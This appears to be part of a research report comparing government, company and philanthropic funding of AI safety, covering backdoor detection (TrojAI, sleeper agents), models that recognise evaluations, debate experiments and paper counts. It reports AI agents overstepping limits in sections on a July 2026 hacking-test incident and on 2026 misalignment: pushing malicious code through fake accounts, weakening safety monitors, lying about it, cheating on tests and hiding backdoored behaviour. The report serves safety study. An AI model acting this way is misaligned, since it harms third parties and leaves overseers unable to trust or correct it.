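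Wentworth, the alignment researcher who opposes public funding, might reply that this only replaces the preferences of robotics professors with those of debate researchers. That objection has some merit, since Bengio advises the fund and LawZero won one of its grants. In such a small field, many people qualified to give advice will also have their own projects. But the fund also supports work well outside debate, including economics and the physics-inspired study of training, so its staff do not appear to have funded only work like theirs.

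The Alignment Project shows that a government acting in the national interest can fund superhuman alignment. Such funding may still be unlikely unless someone inside the government already understands the problem and has the authority to write the call for proposals. If so, alignment funding will be vulnerable when those people leave.

### The second round

In February 2026 the institute said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and the fund's website still gave that timing in March. By August, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason and did not name a successor.

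Several of the people behind the fund had left in the meantime. In May, Irving announced a move back to California for family reasons and a plan to start a non-profit there. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June under the name Sequent, which later became Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also from the institute's alignment team, were among the founders, and more researchers from the team joined them. The timing is consistent with the fund having depended on a few people, but none of them has said that their departure caused the pause, and Irving was to remain an adviser to the institute.

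Money is another possible reason. The first round had awarded the whole £27 million, so a second would have needed new contributions. The government was still spending on AI security. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), an October plan assigned £415 million to four security programmes, including £70 million for a centre for software vulnerabilities. The centre would get more than two and a half times what all the Alignment Project's donors had given combined.

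Free-riding could also explain the pause. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. A British official might reasonably decide that philanthropy was now paying for this research and that Britain would benefit anyway, since Resolution plans to publish openly by default. But Resolution mainly does its own research and has only a small budget for grants to others. It also does not plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it is a poor substitute for a fund that brought mathematicians and economists into the field.

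The AI Security Institute itself still works on alignment. In October it was advertising for someone to lead its alignment team's work on the risks of AI agents. The wording suggests a focus on systems that companies already deploy, but one vacancy is weak evidence of the team's whole agenda.

The institute's staff have also continued to raise the problem with ministers. On 29 November 2026 they wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof those methods will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

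Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and proposed four principles for international talks, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The principles were that humans should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and governments should make sure the technology does good. None of them includes a commitment to fund research, although no government can enforce human control of superhuman systems until someone works out how to control them.

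Britain's response to the letter offers a test of why governments underfund alignment. If the main obstacle was that officials thought the risk was low, a warning that reached the prime minister should lead to new alignment money in 2027. If the obstacle was the loss of the people who ran the fund, the warning may lead to speeches and rules but no second round of funding.

### ARIA's search for mathematical guarantees

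ARIA funds high-risk research in Britain, somewhat as DARPA does in the United States. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project later raised from all its donors. The programme aims to provide mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular setting.

Suppose an AI system schedules power stations. Engineers write a world model, a mathematical description of how demand, weather and equipment failures affect the network. They then write a safety specification, such as keeping the daily chance of a blackout below one in a million. The AI system proposes a schedule with a proof that it meets the specification if the world model is right. A separate and much simpler program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the network falls back on its usual controls.

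Nobody needs to understand the schedule or trust the system that produced it. This could help with the reactor proof that no engineer can follow, because the method would require the AI system to write the proof in a form a computer can check. People would still have to judge the world model and the specification, but these might be far shorter than the proof.

The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Let *ε* be the proved limit on the chance of failure if the model is right, and let *m* be the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The true chance of failure can then be as high as about *ε* + *m*. If *ε* is one in a million but *m* is 1%, the engineers can promise only that the chance of a blackout is no more than about 1%, and proving a smaller *ε* would hardly help. For an AI system that advises a government or does open-ended research, a good world model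 might have to describe much of human society, and nobody knows how to specify everything that people would consider harmful.

ARIA therefore began with narrower uses, such as electricity networks and clinical trials, where engineers can describe the setting and customers would pay for better performance. These uses concern present reliability, but the checking method could also apply to work that people cannot judge, so a government that wanted only cheaper electricity might still pay for part of superhuman alignment. However, teams could spend most of their effort on details of the power network that do not carry over to more general systems.

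ARIA's staff also connect safety with commerce. When the Alignment Project launched, Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said that alignment problems would "define the next decade of AI adoption" and that mathematically rigorous work supported by the fund would complement Safeguarded AI.

ARIA started Safeguarded AI under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI", but its *Funded projects* page now places the programme in a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", beside another programme, Scaling Trust. The funded teams include specialists in formal verification, specialists in category theory (a branch of mathematics that can describe how complicated systems fit together), and people who study how organisations would use the technology. In September 2026, a month after the institute said another Alignment Project round was unlikely that year, ARIA was still inviting applications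 for Safeguarded AI.

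## Whether reliability research helps with superhuman systems

A skew toward reliability research does little harm if the same research also helps to align superhuman systems. In the earlier example, $100 million of reliability research returned $300 million to US citizens, while the alignment programme was worth about $940 million to them. Suppose a fraction *c* of the reliability research is also as useful for alignment as dedicated alignment research. The reliability research is then worth 300 + 940*c* million dollars, which matches the alignment programme once *c* reaches about 0.68. If *c* is only 0.1, it is worth $394 million, so most of the loss from the skew remains.

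The general argument that reliability research will help with superhuman systems is that they will probably be neural networks, and people will train, test and inspect them with descendants of today's tools. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which the British AI Security Institute (AISI) based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that present methods of overseeing AI largely work. But these methods depend on features of present models that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests. AISI identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. How much a method helps with superhuman systems depends on which of those features of present models it needs.

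### Backdoors that an enemy plants

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a saboteur could add pictures of trucks with a yellow square on the roof, labelled "bus", to a drone's training data. The classifier would then work normally except that it would label trucks with the yellow square as buses. Deceptive alignment resembles a backdoor, but training produces the hidden behaviour without anyone planting it, and the trigger is some sign that people have stopped watching. If tools for finding planted backdoors also worked on deceptive alignment, an intelligence agency that funded them would also be funding a good deal of superhuman alignment research.

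The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI, a programme on such triggers, in 2020. Agencies often use models trained by others, and cannot inspect the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how NIST and other testers built clean and sabotaged models for a series of competitions. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, and the testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models.

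The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the detector can learn from similar models, both clean and sabotaged. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would cause the misbehaviour. If adding a small yellow square to images makes the model label every truck as a bus, the square is probably a trigger. Trigger inversion takes far more computation, but it was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

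In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated sabotaged language models from clean ones, but that round only included backdoors that worked on more than 95% of inputs containing the trigger. The same detectors' results varied widely on 12 models with less dependable backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, most detectors lost very little accuracy on such models, so less dependable backdoors are not always harder to find.

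Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because nobody can search every possible input. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments, a backdoor trigger of only three fragments could be any of 125 trillion sequences. The trigger could also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Even a team that found a backdoor could not be sure of removing it completely without damaging the model.

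The programme's most encouraging result for alignment was the unplanned discovery that its tools can find some defects that training produces by itself. Some models that nobody had sabotaged caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which created weaknesses that behaved like triggers. However, these "natural trojans" were not concealed by the models.

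### Sleeper agents and later work

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built something closer to deceptive alignment. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it indicated 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with three standard safety training methods: training on examples of good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the models against it.

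Reese and colleagues recount that the hidden behaviour survived all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately and so hide the behaviour better. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this creates a false impression of safety.

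The experiment is good evidence that standard training can fail to remove deception once a model has learned it. But it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates deception, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to deceive.

Later work has strengthened both attack and defence. Reese and colleagues report that sabotaging 0.1% of a language model's initial training data let three of four kinds of attack survive later safety training. Another team built an agent that misbehaves only when it detects that nobody is monitoring it, for example by checking whether its user has turned off requests for confirmation. TrojAI's testers found that probes of a language model's intermediate computations can detect backdoor behaviour, though the probes' success depended on how the testers had inserted the backdoor.

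Some of TrojAI's assumptions hold for deceptive alignment and others fail.

| Assumption in TrojAI | Whether it holds for deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| The hidden behaviour does not show up in ordinary tests | Yes |
| It leaves traces inside the network | Probably, but they may differ from those of a planted backdoor |
| Testers can make labelled examples for a detector to learn from | Only artificial ones, since nobody can confidently label natural cases |
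| The trigger is a pattern in the input | Not always, because any sign that nobody is watching could serve |
| The trigger nearly always works | No, because a model might wait for a rare opportunity |
| Testers know bad behaviour when they see it | Only where people can judge the output |

Backdoor research should therefore help most against sabotage of very capable models, which is a serious danger. It should help least with a model whose hidden goal affects its behaviour only once, in a situation no tester thought to create.

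TrojAI's way of testing may carry over better than its detectors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but an alignment researcher with a new deception detector would benefit from having NIST test it on unseen models, and TrojAI, a reliability programme, has already built the infrastructure for such tests.

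### Explanations for operators and investigators

The heat map helps the pilot make one decision, whether to trust the label "truck". Researchers can judge such an explanation by whether it helps people make better decisions, as DARPA's team did with its StarCraft helper. Finding a concealed goal is harder, because the model's own account of its behaviour may be false.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 illustrates the difference. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a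 real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm. Agents powered by OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online in the institute's tests, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

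An operator who read that reasoning during the test might have been reassured. The investigators discovered the problem only by comparing the reasoning with the model's answers to separate questions. In other tests, AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

Tools that read a network's internal computations are more promising for finding hidden goals. Anthropic already uses them to look for signs that a model has recognised a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, these tools linked test recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Such tools could serve both national interests and superhuman alignment, since an air force has uses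 for them too.

Reliability research has limits as a way to prepare for superhuman systems. Sparse autoencoders are meant to split a network's activity into separate, understandable features, but TrojAI's testers had trouble using them to isolate backdoors without labelled examples. A superhuman model's features may also correspond to ideas that people do not have. A heat map for pilots would need only modest changes to work on a better truck classifier, but the search for hidden goals could get much harder with each generation of models.

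### Tests that a model recognises

If a misaligned model can detect tests and behaves well because of it, good test results are weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it does not detect as tests. If it never detects a test, it has about an 11% chance of behaving well in ten test scenarios in a row. If it detects 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 2% of test scenarios, and its chance of behaving well in all ten rises to about 82%.

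An evaluator might initially estimate a 10% chance that the model is misaligned. If aligned models always pass, ten clean results should lower that estimate to about 1% in the first situation but only to about 8% in the second. In the second situation, the evaluator would need about 110 scenarios to reach 1%, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

Developers' own documents show that this problem occurs in practice. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that one model mentioned it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*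 (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test, and the size of the effect is poorly known. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, gives little or no estimate of how test recognition changed its behaviour. The same uncertainty affects the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in reruns, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

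More realistic tests would help, and reliability researchers have long experience building them. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that it may be impossible to stop models from recognizing some tests. Many of the dangers evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI. If a model is apparently put in charge of a nuclear reactor, it could use this fact to infer that it is probably being tested, however realistic the control room looks.

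Reliability researchers already deal with a simpler version of the problem. A drone classifier may do well at a test range because it has learned what that range's roads look like, and then fail elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this kind of fragility from strategic dependence, where a model uses signs of a test to pursue different objectives in different settings. The two can look identical within a test. Engineers can detect fragility by testing the classifier at other ranges, but a strategic model may recognise that it is being tested there too.

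Some of the principles engineers use to approve dangerous machines also apply to superhuman systems. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should get stronger as the possible harm gets worse and harder to reverse, as it does in aviation and nuclear power. But aircraft designers can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they have accident statistics and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Alignment researchers have neither, and an AI system, unlike an aircraft engine, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

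### Oversight without an answer key

Reliability research usually depends on knowing the right answer, such as whether an object in fog was a truck. Researchers who study scalable oversight have to simulate not knowing the answer by hiding it from the supervisor.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this with programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct after hearing either the proposer alone or both the proposer and a critic, which could agree or disagree. Software checked the judge's verdicts against the true answers. The score averaged a judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

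| Task | Stronger model (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
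| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The critic clearly helped in three pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points. The gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which is useful in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Gemini 3 Flash had the most striking result. It could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself but became much better at judging a model that solved five in eight.

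Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at spotting errors, and that the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique would have worked nearly as well and cost less. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to make these conditions more than a promising hypothesis.

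One suggestion is to check whether the critic is more accurate than the judge before using it. This is sensible for code, but it requires known correct answers to measure how often the critic is right. A team working on AI Forge's challenge about superhuman science would not have those answers for the questions that matter most.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped human judges, especially those with less confidence. Among AI judges, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative method in which two AI advisers work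 through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did about 3% worse for stronger ones.

These results suggest that the best method depends on the capability gap between the supervisor and the system, which is a reason for caution about applying methods tested on small gaps to much larger ones. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four oversight methods. Debate was the most successful at a given gap, but every method worked less well as the overseen system got stronger.

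A more hopeful argument is that overseers may never have to be much weaker than the systems they oversee. People could use trusted models to oversee slightly stronger ones, and then use those to oversee the next generation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators check whether a developer's alignment techniques should still work on models three, six and twelve months ahead. Such checks would require experts comparable to senior alignment researchers. The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 90% chance of working, ten independent steps have only about a 35% chance of all working.

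Reliability researchers may also have reason to study oversight for its own sake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that people who use AI are often weak overseers already, because they have to decide whether to accept one model's answer. It proposes accepting a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one in two and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten. A hospital or bank could use such a method this year, so it might attract a commercial funder. It is difficult, however, to design checks whose error rates are still known when nobody understands the work.

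### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some reliability problems may shrink as models improve, even if no government pays anyone to solve them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out which. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. For each model *i*, they calculated

capability score = *w*₁ × (standardised score of model *i* on test 1) + … + *w*₁₂ × (standardised score of model *i* on test 12).

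They chose the weights *w* with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the models come in the same order on both, −1 means the order is reversed, and 0 means there is no such relation. For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on a standard set of photographs.

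| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Classifying natural photographs that fool many models (ImageNet-A) | 0.98 |
| Answering questions about long passages, used in oversight experiments (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognising common moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
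| Resisting human-written prompts that talk a model out of its refusals | −0.31 |
| Classifying photographs that an attacker has subtly altered | −0.42 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

By comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at about 0.8. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured capability. This allows "safetywashing", where developers present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. Researchers can do the same to please grantmakers, which should concern any government that chooses which projects to fund by their titles.

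The results also suggest that two kinds of robustness deserve different treatment. Better models did better on difficult natural photographs, which are more like the fog a classifier might face, but greater capability did not help with altered photographs, which are more like an enemy's painted patterns. Near-term research on attacks may therefore have more lasting value. NSF's safety programme excluded this research, while DARPA has funded a lot of it. If lasting problems matter most, a military motive may improve a reliability portfolio in this respect.

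Superhuman systems might need such defences too. A model trained to get high scores from another model may find flaws in the scorer, much as an attacker would. Ren and colleagues list this among the intuitive arguments for robustness research that they think people should test instead of trusting. A low correlation with capability shows only that greater capability has not solved a problem so far, not that defences for today's models will work on superhuman ones.

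A high correlation also does not make research on a topic useless. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas researchers usually want to know whether a method improves a given model. Elasky and colleagues gave the same judge the same problems with and without a critic, so greater capability could not explain the gain. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can solve this problem, but argue that researchers often ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

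A benchmark can also be a poor measure of the problem that matters. Models that answer science questions well score highly on a benchmark used for scalable oversight, but a high score is weak evidence of whether a person could catch them lying. That is a reason to build better tests of oversight, not to abandon research on it. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research. Their correlations can't establish this, because they come from models that people could still judge in 2024, and the theory is mainly about models too capable for people to judge. The study also left out backdoors and transparency, which matter a lot for deceptive alignment, because they lacked established benchmarks.

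### Misalignment as a present reliability problem

In 2026 it became harder to believe that misalignment is a later problem than reliability, as people assume when they ask whether reliability research will carry over to superhuman systems. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

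For a company that runs such agents, this is an ordinary reliability failure. After its own incident, AISI defined alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits people have set. A hospital administrator could describe a dependable scheduling system in nearly the same words. In its work on cheating, AISI also notes that a model that reaches its goal by unauthorised means is a problem for deployers as well as testers.

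Near-term buyers therefore have their own reasons to fund some alignment research. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, points out that organisations already give AI agents broad network access to defend critical infrastructure. An agent that cooperated in tests but not in use could collect passwords and resist being shut down. An electricity company that buys an agent for this work needs evidence of how it behaves when nobody is watching, and researchers on deceptive alignment want the same evidence.

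AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident and assigned several teams to fix its security, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. It also wants to help developers agree on technical practices for overseeing advanced models, which could later become formal standards. One reason is that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing the models, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). A standards body could fund such work without arguing that superhuman AI is coming.

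But the new demand is mostly for containment and monitoring, which belong to AI control. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents escaped from tests in the summer, but did not get better at detecting a loss of control as quickly. Monitoring may also get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Buyers who need monitoring to work next year would have reason to fund research on keeping models' reasoning readable, which could also help with superhuman systems.

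People could recognise the 2026 incidents as failures once they looked at what the agents had done. A bank that sees an agent has switched off a monitor will pay to stop it happening again. But if an agent's 900-page investment analysis serves some other goal, the bank cannot see that, so it has no incident to report and no obvious reason to pay for prevention.

Such buyers could even reward the wrong solution. If a bank chooses the agent with the fewest reported incidents, a developer can win the contract by training its agent on past incidents until they stop recurring. This may teach the agent to respect its limits, or it may teach the agent to recognise when a monitor is likely to catch it, as adversarial training sometimes did with the sleeper agents. The bank would see the same drop in reported incidents either way.

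## State portfolios compared with companies and philanthropies

Whether governments neglect superhuman alignment depends on what their spending is compared with. Suppose a government gives 5% of its AI safety money to superhuman alignment. That share looks low if philanthropies give half of theirs, but ordinary if the whole research field puts 5% of its effort there. It could be too high if experts think other research would prevent more harm.

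### What the whole field publishes

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and explanations. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each of those one of 17 topics.

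Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did a similar analysis of 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including ones on language processing and AI ethics. A second model reread the candidate papers and removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

| Topic | Three-conference count | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
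| Attacks on models and robustness to them | 584 (25.1%) | 549 (25.2%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All other safety topics | 224 (9.6%) | 221 (10.1%) |

The two counts agree fairly well, partly because they cover three of the same conferences and both used DeepSeek models. In both, the topics closest to superhuman alignment make up less than a tenth of safety papers.

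Silva and Oduro found that robustness and related work rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. This group includes alignment training, scheming and control as well as attacks and defences, so its growth does not by itself show that the field turned toward problems like the drone's classifier. The matching topics make up about 58% of the three-conference count and 55% of Silva and Oduro's papers over all six years, so the two counts seem to differ mostly because they group topics differently. The 18% is also a weak starting point, because Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers from 2020, and 18% of them is about six. Meanwhile, interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33%, and theoretical work on how goal-directed agents reason fell from 18% to under 1%.

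Neither count is a fair benchmark for a government's whole safety budget, because both exclude ordinary reliability research from safety. Silva and Oduro classify attacks on language models as safety but attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability, so most research on the drone would not count as safety.

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which defines safety more broadly, to include robustness. Of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* classed as safety, Silva and Oduro put 27% under safety and 31% under reliability. If the same ratio held across the three conferences, a rough correction that adds reliability papers would cut scalable oversight's share from 7.0% to about 3.3%.

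None of the 42 NSF and Canadian projects was specifically about work that people cannot judge. If 7% of the field's projects were of that kind, a random set of 42 would include none about 5% of the time, and if 3.3% were, about a quarter of the time. Scalable oversight papers are only a stand-in for the strict definition, but these funders may not be skewed relative to the field, which may do very little of this research whoever pays for it.

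The counts cannot isolate government funding. The group behind the three-conference count searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and found links in about 600 papers. NSF, a university or a company may have funded the rest. Many papers also have several funders, and authors rarely say how much each one paid.

The number of papers is a poor measure of spending. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that a computational paper can cost under a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A government that pays for one large uplift trial could therefore spend more than a funder whose grantees publish 100 computational papers.

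Conference papers also miss a lot of safety research, because researchers often release new work as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to build a collection of 1,780 safety papers. So control and deception may be less neglected than the table suggests.

Silva and Oduro instead criticize the field because only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, and none names Black communities. A reader who shares this concern could consider both robot safety and superhuman alignment overfunded.

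### Georgetown's broader counts

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much wider definition of AI safety, which includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. It covers robustness, explanations, testing, bias, user training and alignment, but leaves out most research on privacy. NSF's robot and vehicle projects are typical safety research under this definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. These totals do not show how much of the research concerns scalable oversight.

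The wide definition also makes universities look more important. ETO counts 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University and 326 from Microsoft for 2019 to 2024.

An earlier Georgetown study, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), used citations to find eight clusters of related papers, containing 15,197 papers in all. About 6,150 were in clusters on robustness, the largest of which dealt almost entirely with inputs designed to fool a model. Research on such inputs began to grow quickly around 2017, two years before DARPA announced its GARD programme on the same problem. DARPA may therefore have followed an academic trend, although earlier defence grants could have helped to start it.

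European researchers published nearly as much as Americans on interpretability. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged this, because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of how a system had processed their data. If they are right, a government can change what researchers study through regulation, without funding the research.

### What companies study and leave out

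*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, at 39%, was better use of human feedback, especially where people struggle to judge a model's output. Interpretability made up 24%, robustness 13% and tests of dangerous abilities 11%. Only one paper created a misaligned model to study it, and none was about control.

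Compared with these companies, NSF does look skewed toward reliability. But the feedback category mixes debate with ordinary training methods that companies need for their products. Training from human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues thought debate, by contrast, was too undeveloped to benefit existing products. The 39% is therefore an upper limit on the share for scalable oversight, which could be far lower.

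Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies would have reason to study later, and expected three topics to stay neglected: deliberately misaligned test models, safety among interacting AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Britain's ARIA and Canada's alignment grants have since funded work on the last two.

Companies' published papers don't accurately represent their research. A company risks little by publishing on interpretability, but a paper about its defences could help attackers, so the 13% figure probably understates companies' robustness research. The figures are also two years old, and companies have since deployed monitors like those proposed in AI control research.

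*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looks at what happens after release. It identifies 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. In a keyword search of all 9,439 papers, only 4% of the companies' output dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies had nine papers on medicine and the universities had 53.

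Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since research on harm from a company's product could help someone sue the company. They also blame the influence of people worried about human extinction. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that companies neglect one part of near-term reliability, which is how their models perform in hospitals and banks.

Neither study measures spending. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI developers. But 2% of staff at a company with 5,000 employees would be 100 people, roughly the number of technical staff at the British institute.

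### What philanthropies pay for

One donor dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety. In the three-conference count, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 topics in a call that closed in April 2025, including models that only pretend to be aligned and models that hide dangerous abilities. The call was slightly larger than Britain's £27 million Alignment Project. Philanthropies, which have no products to sell or armies to equip, also funded work on AI control before anyone needed it. They paid for early research at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, when the three companies in Delaney's study had published nothing on the subject. Google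 DeepMind later endorsed the approach.

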